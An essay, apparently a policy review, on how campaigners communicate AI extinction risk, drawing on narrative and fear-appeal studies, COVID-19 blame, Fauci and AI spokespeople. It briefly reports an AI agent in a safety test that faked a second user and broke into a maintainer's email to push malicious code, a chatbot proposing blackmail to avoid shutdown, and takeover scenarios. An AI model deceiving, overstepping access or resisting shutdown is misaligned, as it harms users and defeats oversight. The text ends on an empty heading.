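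Documentaries have a reasonable record of changing what viewers want to do. The paper cites studies of *An Inconvenient Truth* on climate change, *Blackfish* on captive killer whales and *Cowspiracy* on eating meat. Jessica Nolan found that *An Inconvenient Truth* made viewers more willing to cut their emissions, but that this willingness didn't necessarily lead to action a month later. *Blackfish* probably had the clearest result. SeaWorld, the company it criticised, lost visitors and in 2016 stopped breeding killer whales. Viewers could see the animals, knew which company kept them, and could act by not buying a ticket. A documentary on extinction risk from AI can also name the companies, but boycotting a chatbot would do little to stop them building more powerful systems.

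### Making a distant danger feel close

Two recent studies tested whether a more personal story can have an effect that a photograph cannot. Both examined psychological distance, which is how far off a danger feels in time, place, likelihood or relevance to oneself. Both used AI to produce the stories, but neither was about the risk of extinction from AI.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a program that helps people write about how a hypothetical future event would affect their own lives. Participants fill in a form about themselves, and the program writes the opening of a story in which the event affects them. They then continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the program suggests a few words whenever they pause. The first experiment had 1,007 participants and used a story about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government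 had cut grants for training specialists. The second had 894 participants and used a story about an attack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day.

The researchers compared these writers with people who read a professionally written story on the same subject, and with people who used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The figures are differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

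| Effect of writing with the program | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The program made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed what people wanted the government to do much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage and was more politically divisive. Part of the gap might also come from the measurements, because the first experiment measured attitudes with two questions and the second with seven.

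The other study, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), found no effect on policy. American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong action and one after little. Some read a factual report, while others read letters that an AI system had written as if from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child, using the child's name and age.

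Among the 1,654 parents who read both scenarios, the letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 by more than half a point on a seven-point scale. They made no detectable difference to support for climate policy or to donations to a tree-planting charity. A letter from the reader's own child was no more effective than one from a stranger. More people in the letter groups than in the report group seem to have dropped out or skipped a scenario, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable.

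Parents who read the letters rated the good future 0.3 to 0.4 points less likely than parents who read the report did. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they treat it cautiously. If the finding holds up, campaigners who tell a vivid story can make people care more about the outcome but also doubt that anyone can bring it about. Witte's model predicts that this doubt will stop them acting.

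Extinction risk from AI has something in common with both satellites and climate change. Most people have not thought much about it, and it was not yet a settled party issue when it began to reach a wide audience. Both facts favour the larger effect that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. But the satellite story worked partly by showing people how much they relied on satellites in their own day. About a third of the favourable comments were about this discovery, and they often mentioned paying by card. A story about losing control of AI could begin the same way, with a bank or hospital whose systems no longer respond to staff, but it would be much harder to keep the story believable all the way to extinction. Even with satellites, the most common complaint was that the scenario was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

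Some participants also became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about the policy. In the satellite experiment, people complained that the story didn't explain how better security would have prevented the attack. A story about AI would have to include the law that could have prevented the disaster and make that law seem likely to work. Otherwise, readers would finish it frightened but without a policy to ask for.

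Both teams questioned people right after the task, so nobody knows whether the feeling of closeness lasts a week. The method also works just as well for invented dangers, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their program to make one feel personal. They told participants about the general scenario beforehand, but a campaigner could skip that step.

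## Villains and blame

Villain framing means telling a story about a danger so that an identifiable person or group is to blame. This can make people angry even when the danger itself hasn't changed. A flood frightens people, but many will also be furious if they learn that an official knew the levee was weak and did nothing. A virus has no intentions, which makes it a poor villain, but people soon found others to blame for COVID-19.

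### What anger does that fear doesn't

Psychologists usually trace the difference between fear and anger to how people judge their situation. Fear goes with uncertainty and a sense of having little control, while anger goes with the belief that somebody caused the harm, could have acted differently and can be stopped.

About two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues prompted some of 973 Americans to dwell on what frightened them about the attacks, and others on what angered them. The frightened participants thought further harm more likely and planned more precautions than the angry ones, who were keener on punitive policies such as deporting foreigners without valid visas. Nicholas Valentino and his colleagues reported in 2011 that anger also did more than anxiety to make Americans take part in election campaigns.

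This is a mixed result for AI campaigners. Frightened people who doubt the remedy may deny the danger, whereas angry people have somebody to confront, which may be enough to get them to a protest. But if anger lowers people's sense of risk, as it did in Lerner's experiment, a campaign could attract protesters who are furious with AI companies but less worried about extinction than before. Lerner's participants were thinking about terrorism, so the effect might not carry over to AI.

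### Heroes, victims and villains

Political scientists who use the narrative policy framework study policy arguments as stories in which heroes fix the problem, victims suffer from it or fear it, and villains cause it.

*Characters matter* (Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues, 2019) tested some of these characters in messages about flood risk along the Yellowstone River in Montana. The researchers interviewed 45 residents to learn how local people talked about floods, and used that vocabulary to write their stories. Then 90 people in three flood-prone towns listened to eight messages and turned a dial to show, second by second, how positive or negative they felt. Plain scientific messages left people feeling negative, whether they gave the odds of a flood or said that one was certain to come eventually. Stories about victims did at most slightly better. Stories about a hero, or about a victim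 who becomes a hero, made people feel positive. None of the stories had a villain, and the dial readings can't show whether anyone prepared for a flood afterwards.

A larger experiment did include a villain. Guenther and Shanahan (2020), in *Communicating risk in human-wildlife interactions*, surveyed 3,200 adults in Queensland and New South Wales in May 2019, when Australians were arguing over flying foxes, the large fruit bats that had moved into towns as people cleared their habitat. Each participant read one of three imitation Facebook posts. One gave neutral facts about the bats, one described them as harming people, and one described them as suffering because of people. Half the posts had a photograph. Participants then rated their emotions, how bats were likely to affect their health, money and quality of life, and five policies, including protecting the bats and driving them out of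 towns.

The villain story had the largest effect on support for policies, by affecting people's emotions and their sense of risk. The photograph made people feel less negative about the bats in the villain story, perhaps because flying foxes have furry, fox-like faces. Adding the photograph to the neutral facts did not change support for policies.

Guenther and Shanahan randomly assigned the posts people saw, but not the emotions they felt, so the links from emotion to perceived risk to policy views are less certain than the effect of the story itself. They also combined all the emotions into one score from negative to positive, which can't separate anger from fear or disgust. Still, the result suggests that a villain need not be human, though it may help if people can hear and smell it from their gardens.

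A story can also change behaviour without a villain. *Visual policy narrative messaging improves COVID-19 vaccine uptake* describes three versions of a message that casts the reader as a hero who, by getting vaccinated, protects themselves, their own circle or the wider community. All three raised vaccination compared with a risk message that had no characters, though who was protected made some difference.

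Campaigners often choose a villain anyway, and the framework's idea of a "devil shift" suggests one reason. *Public contestation over agricultural pollution* explains that groups that expect to lose a political fight exaggerate how powerful and wicked their opponents are. This draws more people into the fight, which helps the losing side and is something the winning side wants to avoid. In the argument over AI, both sides have reason to think they are losing, because the campaigners have far less money than the companies and the companies face a hostile public.

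### China and the "Chinese virus"

Blaming China had some basis in fact. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease, and Chinese officials were slow to admit that it spread between people. But much of the hostility fell on people who had nothing to do with the Chinese government.

Trump began calling COVID-19 the "Chinese virus" on Twitter on 16 March 2020, against the World Health Organization's advice not to name diseases after places. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* cites research in which three weeks of such language in the media cancelled out 13 years of declining bias. Americans exposed to it, especially conservatives, were more likely to see Asian Americans as foreign. The virus was also spreading during those three weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the change the label caused.

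Research on Twitter has a similar weakness. *Deciphering culturally-coded institutional responses to COVID-19 adversity and anti-Asian hate* cites an analysis by Yulin Hswen and colleagues of posts from 9 to 23 March, when anti-Asian sentiment rose. The analysis found such sentiment in about half of the hashtags used alongside #chinesevirus and a fifth of those used alongside #covid19. People who were already hostile probably preferred #chinesevirus, so the gap doesn't measure how the label affected opinions.

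Reports of harassment and violence also rose. *Psychological Distress and Behavioral Vigilance in Response to Minority Stress and Threat* cites a Justice Department figure that anti-Asian incidents increased by 77% between 2019 and 2020. Stop AAPI Hate, a website that community groups set up in March 2020, had collected 11,467 reports by the end of March 2022. It has no earlier figures for comparison, and many victims never report incidents.

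The victims were often not Chinese. *Considerations of Racism and Data Equity Among Asian Americans* reports that Chinese people made 43.5% of the reports to the website, Koreans 16.8%, and Filipino, Japanese and Vietnamese people 8 or 9% each. It concludes from the research on bias, the tweets and the crime figures that the label contributed to the hostility. That seems reasonable, since each kind of evidence has different weaknesses. But the label was not the only cause. Hate crimes against Asian people rose by 31% between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic, and incidents kept rising after Trump left office.

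People could blame China and still take the virus seriously, as Tucker Carlson did in February 2020. Having a villain may have helped him interest his conservative viewers in the danger early, but any such benefit came with harm to other people.

### People who broke the rules

Once governments had made rules, people began to blame those who broke them. In March 2020, police in Derbyshire, England, posted drone footage of people walking in the Peak District and called their trips non-essential. That summer, British newspapers printed photographs of crowded beaches, and readers were outraged. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told MPs in February 2021 that he knew of no outbreak linked to a beach anywhere in the world.

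The outrage also misled people about what their neighbours were doing. Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in the *BMJ* in January 2021 that most people in Britain were following the rules, and that violations attract attention because they are unusual. Far fewer people isolated for the full period when they had symptoms, but Reicher and Drury thought this was mainly because they couldn't afford to. A man who goes to work with a cough because he has no sick pay looks like a villain to his neighbours, and treating him as one reduces the pressure on the government to provide sick pay.

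Dominic Cummings differed from other rule-breakers because he worked for the people who made the rules. The anger at him reduced trust in the government within days. A government that encourages the public to condemn rule-breakers should make sure that its own staff follow the rules.

### Fauci as the villain

Most Americans saw Fauci as a hero at the start of 2020, but many of them saw him as a villain by the end of the year. His role hardly changed in that time. He went on television and told people how to avoid the virus. People who feared the disease saw this as fixing the problem, while those who blamed their troubles on the restrictions saw it as causing the problem. Trust in him fell for complicated reasons, but losing trust in a doctor is very different from wanting to hurt him.

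In August 2022 a federal judge sentenced a West Virginia man to 37 months in prison for emails that threatened to kill Fauci and members of his family. CBS News' *Man who threatened to kill Dr. Fauci sentenced to 3 years* reported that he sent them because officials were talking about the coronavirus and how to prevent its spread. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Who Made Threats Against Dr. Anthony Fauci and Other Federal Officials*, he also admitted threatening Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, the federal health official Rachel Levine, a state official in Massachusetts and a religious leader. Most Americans could not have named all of these people, so spreading a message across many lesser-known speakers doesn't necessarily keep them safe.

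Fauci's opponents in Congress have continued to pursue him since he retired. In August, a Senate committee voted 8 to 7 to hold him in contempt, according to Greene (2026), in *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*. Its chairman, Rand Paul, had repeatedly promised in public to see Fauci "behind bars". Contempt carries up to a year in prison, but Barbara McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, called the vote largely symbolic because the full Senate was unlikely to approve the resolution. Less than two weeks later, David Morens, once Fauci's senior adviser, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States, as Etzel (2026) reports in *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*. The plea allowed Fauci's critics to cite a real crime, though one committed by his former adviser.

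The devil shift doesn't explain these attacks very well, since by 2026 Fauci's critics controlled the White House and the Senate and had no obvious need to widen the fight. Perhaps a villain also helps keep supporters together after they have won. Brandenburg argues that prosecuting Fauci could weaken the government's ability to protect people's health. It could certainly discourage the next official from speaking plainly.

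In early 2020, health agencies said the enemy was a virus. Within a year or so, large numbers of Americans were blaming China, their neighbours or Anthony Fauci, the agencies' best-known doctor. Anyone who raises public alarm about AI should expect to have as little control over who gets blamed.

### Whom Americans would blame for AI

Leaders of AI companies are already easy to cast as villains. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In March 2020, by contrast, most Americans trusted Fauci and few distrusted him.

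In the same poll, 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People had to choose, so the 52% may also worry about AI escaping control. But the answers suggest that a warning whose villain is a machine would be less persuasive to about half the public.

One reason may be that people find it hard to be angry with software. They can't shame it, sue it or vote it out of office, and it isn't clear that it could have chosen to behave better. The Australian experiment shows that a non-human villain can work, but its readers already knew what flying foxes were like. Most people would probably think of a rogue AI system the way they think of a river in a flood, as something frightening that nobody can reason with.

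A campaigner could present AI as the hazard and blame its makers, as one might blame officials who knew a levee was weak. People who warn of extinction already believe something close to this. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, then kept building more powerful systems. A story about that decision has a human villain and doesn't require anyone to imagine what a machine might want.

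But the poll didn't ask which humans people had in mind. They may have been thinking of scammers, terrorists or the Chinese government rather than chief executives. Each villain calls for a different remedy. Fear of scammers leads to rules on how people may use AI, which do little to limit how powerful it becomes. Fear of China could make Americans want their own companies to go faster, as Sputnik made them want bigger rockets. Campaigners for a pause need people to blame the AI race itself, or the companies in it, and blaming most other villains would hurt their cause.

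### The case for anger at the companies

Some campaigners want to use the public's distrust. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, makes their case in detail ("normies" are ordinary people outside the field). It begins with a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, which drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all of them white. Yet an NBC News poll around that time found that voters viewed AI even less favourably, on balance, than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. The article concludes that the public is already angry and that the people who worry about extinction are failing to reach it.

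Alex McCoy, who is building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence by itself and needs allies who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres. McCoy calls these grievances symptoms of one disease, a small set of unaccountable billionaire investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to make unsafe AI "bad for business". Companies depend on customers, workers and investors, so an angry public can put pressure on them without waiting for Congress or an international treaty.

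This would give frightened people something to do, which most warnings about extinction have not done. But the grievances may not all have the same cause. A reader replying on Transformer pointed out that loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the people who oversee it, is a different problem from a few people having too much power. An AI system that escaped from a publicly owned laboratory would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from a billionaire's. A public angry about concentrated power might also demand that the government break up the largest AI companies, which would leave more companies in the race and make it harder for them to agree on a pause.

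Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks it would end up abandoning extinction risk, its reason for existing, because popular demands, such as a halt to new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks a badly run movement could lose AI safety its two main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. Both could be right, since a movement might be necessary to get any law passed and still get the wrong one passed.

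### The risk of becoming a party cause

Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking billionaires, was among the first prominent politicians to take up extinction risk. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute in Berkeley. This is an encouraging start for McCoy's argument, but another reader on Transformer warned that if campaigners tie AI safety to a long list of left-wing causes, Republicans will come to oppose it, and that a purely left-wing movement can't persuade a right-wing administration.

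The reader thought the populist right could come to fear AI for its own reasons, such as mass unemployment that leaves people living on government payments and unable to better themselves through work. As an example, the reader cited Republican senator Mike Lee's plan to sell federal land, which Trump's own supporters helped defeat.

Many Republicans and many Democrats must distrust AI executives, because 74% of adults do, far more than support either party. But trust in Fauci also crossed party lines until the president turned against him. If the best-known critics of AI companies are all on the left, the companies' allies could tell Republicans that attacks on AI are attacks on business, or on the president. People who dislike the executives today might then come to dislike the protesters more.

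A campaign could reduce this risk by recruiting critics from both parties before either party's leaders take a position. It would also have to choose its grievances carefully, since anger at executives who endanger children is easier to share across parties than anger at billionaires in general.

### Campaigners as the villains

The companies' defenders also cast the people behind warnings about AI as villains. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Others claim that warnings from inside the companies are marketing. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) had already described a coordinated and well-funded effort to persuade the public and lawmakers that AI threatens humanity's existence.

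Brownell's evidence was mostly about money and connections. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the two famous open letters of 2023, had both received grants from Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million to OpenAI and paid the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. Many of the people involved were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good.

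Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI research who refused to sign the first letter, told Brownell he had read the main books on the risk. He said he found no real argument in them, only people "using all the levers to generate fear". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, who signed both letters, replied that he belonged to neither organisation and was not an effective altruist. The Future of Life Institute said it had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020.

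None of this shows that the warnings are wrong. Public campaigns cost money, and a donor who thought AI might kill everyone would likely fund some. The industry has spent heavily too. A network of pro-AI political funds that relies on investors and executives has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. But people who suspect a hidden motive may stop listening, as many Republicans did with Fauci, so campaigners have good reason to disclose their funders before somebody else does.

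Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian group concerned with AI, handled the question better than most. He had received about $104,000 from a fund linked to effective altruism. He told Brownell that questioning people's motives was entirely valid, and described the effective altruists he had met as mostly "well-meaning nerds".

Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico whom Brownell also interviewed, had signed the first letter because he worried about jobs and personal data. He declined to sign the second, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thought it manipulative to mention pandemics so soon after people had lived through the deaths and restrictions of COVID-19. Brena is only one person, but he was already sympathetic, and the comparison was part of why he refused.

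Critics also disagree about what kind of villain the campaigners are. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are the devil. The campaigners therefore couldn't satisfy both groups by changing their politics.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly gone next and threatened to kill people inside. Nobody was hurt. According to KVIA, police said he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and their investors.

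California prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. Federal prosecutors brought separate charges and were treating the case as domestic terrorism, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May, Rodriguez reported in Newsday. His lawyer says that he was suffering from acute psychosis and that the charges are excessive. In July the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

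The accused man had written online about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in the public chat forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned it quickly. But on Instagram and Reddit, Transformer found people with no apparent interest in extinction risk joking about the attack and offering to pay the suspect's bail. Many people had reacted similarly to the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, in December 2024.

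One attack by a man who may have been psychotic can't show whether the campaigners' message is to blame. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could talk himself into thinking that violence is justified. But Transformer argues that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking much violence against oil executives, and that a movement gives angry people something better to do. Police arrested two other people within 48 hours over shots fired at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection with the first attacker.

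Campaigners can still take some care over whom they blame. Anger at a company or a missing law can lead to a boycott or a vote, but when the anger is directed at one man, his home is an obvious target. Campaigners are also responsible for their own language. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when recordings emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Opponents can use a few sentences like that to portray campaigners as dangerous, and since April 2026 they can also point to a real attack.

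## Public champions of AI risk and whom the public believes

In the spring of 2020, Fauci had an official post, a daily platform, independence from any industry that profited from the virus, broad agreement among doctors, and simple advice to give. Scientists, authors, politicians, celebrities and video makers have tried to warn the public about extinction risk from AI, but none has had all five of these advantages.

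### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 at 75 to speak more freely. Soon afterwards he told a conference that humanity's survival was threatened when "smart things can outsmart us" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). His departure was easy for anyone to understand because he was warning people about his own life's work. He shared the Nobel prize in physics the next year, and broadcasters still call on him. In September 2026 he stunned the presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* by saying it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

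But Hinton had no advice to give. At the 2023 conference he said he wished he had a simple solution but wasn't sure one existed. Witte's model suggests this is a bad way to end a frightening message, even if it is honest.

Hinton's independence is also less simple than his resignation suggests. He had invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called such fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. The investment gave Hinton a reason to play down the danger, so it is hard to accuse him of warning people for profit. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out, asked why he hadn't used his influence during his decade there. She thought he should especially have used it when Google pushed out her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. People asked Birx a similar question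 when she criticised the Trump administration after leaving it.

Yoshua Bengio shared computer science's top prize with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He told O'Brien that he mostly agreed with Hinton, but that simply telling people they were doomed wouldn't help. He stayed at the University of Montreal when the other two took jobs at large technology companies, so he is harder to portray as an industry man. He has since come closer than any other scientist to an official role like Fauci's, as chair of the International AI Safety Report, which draws on experts nominated by about 30 governments. The post gives him access to ministers, but a long report that appears every year or so doesn't make its chair widely known. The report also has to summarise the views of a divided field, which limits how much of his own alarm he can put into it.

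LeCun, the third prizewinner, has long dismissed the fear of extinction, so a journalist looking for a dissenting view on AI risk can quote someone who shared Hinton's prize. In March 2020, a journalist would have had trouble finding a virologist as eminent as Fauci who thought the COVID-19 virus was harmless.

Paul Christiano made the most alarming forecast of the three scientists. He used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and he helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his first point, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would run the world and that even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen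 could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible.

Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Fear appeals tend to work better when they stress the listener's own risk, but few warnings about AI have done so this directly. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he also gave the example of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email.

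Examples like this seem to matter. Engagious (2026) ran focus groups on AI messages in August, expecting that talking about people's current worries would be enough to prepare them for catastrophic risks. It found that participants also needed a real case of harm before those risks seemed plausible. Its example, which involved the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, also led participants to talk about *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the script had mentioned Hollywood.

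Christiano's platform was much smaller than Fauci's. He spoke on three consecutive evenings, in a theatre and online, and the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists an insurer and a telephone company among the sponsors. He hoped governments would abruptly slow or stop AI development, which listeners can't do at home. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Like Birx, he may have more influence as an insider than as a critic, but people will wonder about his independence.

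One of his warnings suggests why it would help if the public had somebody it trusted before a crisis. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports him saying that an AI system resisting control could turn people with different goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the company or the government. It would be late by then to introduce a new expert.

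### Yudkowsky, Soares and Sherman

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have no government post, but they work at a small non-profit and don't sell AI. They also make a specific demand for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same. This is a sensible answer to the feeling that one person's protest is pointless, since nobody has to turn up unless the crowd will be large.

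*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how persuasive their case is in person. Harvard hosted an event about the book in March 2026, with a talk, a conversation presenting both sides, and audience questions. In surveys before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity severely disempowered if nobody impeded its development. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

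That is a large change for one evening, but these people had chosen to attend and were already unusually worried. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and ended at 96%. The study had no comparison group, Soares co-wrote it, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants. The result for newcomers still fits the COVID-19 evidence that speakers have most influence before their listeners have formed a view. The experts' result gives less reason to hope that Yudkowsky and Soares could build a scientific consensus.

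The Center for AI Safety set out to create a national spokesperson when it appointed John Sherman. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, introduced him as a prize-winning journalist whose podcast on AI risk had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. His programme was to include video advertisements, new podcasts, work with influencers and local campaigning. In the announcement he said that extinction would mean "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

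The organisation parted with Sherman about two weeks later over his old remarks about burning down laboratories, so nobody found out whether the plan would have worked. He was a skilled communicator, but he had no scientific reputation to protect him when those remarks surfaced. Fauci had been running his institute for 36 years when most Americans first heard of him, and that record helped him survive his early mistakes.

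### Sanders and Burnham

Politicians already have an office and a platform. Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer. People worried about AI can ask their own representatives to support Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

Voters expect him to attack big companies. He would probably oppose the billionaires behind AI even if the technology were safe, so voters learn little about AI from his warning. They would learn more from a warning by a senator who usually defends business, much as they seem to have learned more from Republican governors' requests to stay at home in 2020.

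Such people may still have time to come forward. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes concern about AI as bipartisan and says the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". He sees an opportunity for either party to win voters over, though a party that took it could make AI a partisan issue.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has much more power than anyone else in this group. On 30 November 2026 he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. He can also bring in a law himself, so he can achieve something without instructing the public. So far he has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. It is too soon to know whether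 his speech changed anyone's mind, and many Britons will judge it by what they already think of him.

### Clergy, royals and actors

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 members of the public also signed.

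Celebrities did poorly in the experiment by Abu-Akel and colleagues, which is a reason not to build a campaign around Prince Harry. But a list of signatories differs from a single endorsement because it can show readers of all kinds that people like them are worried. A conservative who ignores Prince Harry may notice Bannon. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute made this point about a later declaration of AI policy priorities, which brought together Bannon, Sanders, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. These allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

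Religious leaders could be more useful than actors, since they speak to the same people every week and many of their listeners trust them on moral questions. Pope Leo XIV told cardinals in May 2025 that AI was one reason for his choice of name, but he spoke of human dignity, justice and work, not extinction. Religious leaders who join a campaign will probably speak about their own concerns about AI, which may differ from the campaign's.

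### Paying for an audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, has both made its own videos and paid established creators. Its YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. It also sponsored an episode of the popular science channel *SciShow*, which received 1.8 million.

Other groups are doing the same. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks mainly about work and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women, with many viewers in Africa and the African diaspora. She thinks her audience might not otherwise hear from this part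 of the AI world.

Views are a poor measure of persuasion because they include people who stopped watching early or didn't believe the video, and science fans are not a cross-section of the public. Hank Green, who presented the sponsored *SciShow* episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". His honesty helps his own credibility, but viewers of a sponsored warning might reasonably expect the presenter to believe it. They might also wonder who paid for it, a question that Fauci's briefings did not raise.

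Reaching more people may also mean exaggerating. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows about one that did poorly at first. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but he chose the word for its effect on the audience, much as Fauci did with his herd immunity figure. A critic could use that story against Spartz for years.

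The holiday videos that Breza and colleagues tested are the best reason to take creators seriously, since the speakers weren't famous. But those speakers had relevant expertise and asked viewers to stay at home, whereas most creators have no expertise in AI and many of their videos don't ask viewers to do anything. One ControlAI collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which does suggest that viewers can take some action.

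### What each of them lacks

| | Official post | Platform | Ties to AI companies | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fauci in 2020 | Director of a federal institute | White House briefings almost daily | Not applicable | Stay at home, wash hands |
| Hinton | None | Interviews and lectures | Left Google; has invested in Cohere | Nothing specific |
| Bengio | Chairs an international report | Periodic reports and interviews | University professor | Nothing specific |
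| Christiano | None in government | Three lectures | On the OpenAI Foundation's board | Nothing specific |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | None | A bestselling book and interviews | Work at a non-profit | Pledge to march |
| Sanders | US senator | Speeches and online videos | Longstanding critic of big companies | Support his bill |
| Burnham | Prime minister | Constant news coverage | Leads a government | Nothing specific so far |
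| Video creators | None | Regular videos | Campaign groups pay some of them | Sometimes an online action |

Expert agreement would be the hardest of Fauci's advantages to reproduce, and skilled communication could not create it. An official post would be easier, since a government could appoint a chief scientist for AI who takes reporters' questions at a weekly briefing. Such a post might not bring the same prominence, since Birx had both a post and a platform and was still less well known than Fauci. But it would offer an official audience to people warning about AI, who have mostly had to rely on publishers, conference organisers and YouTube to reach the public.

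### Polls on trust

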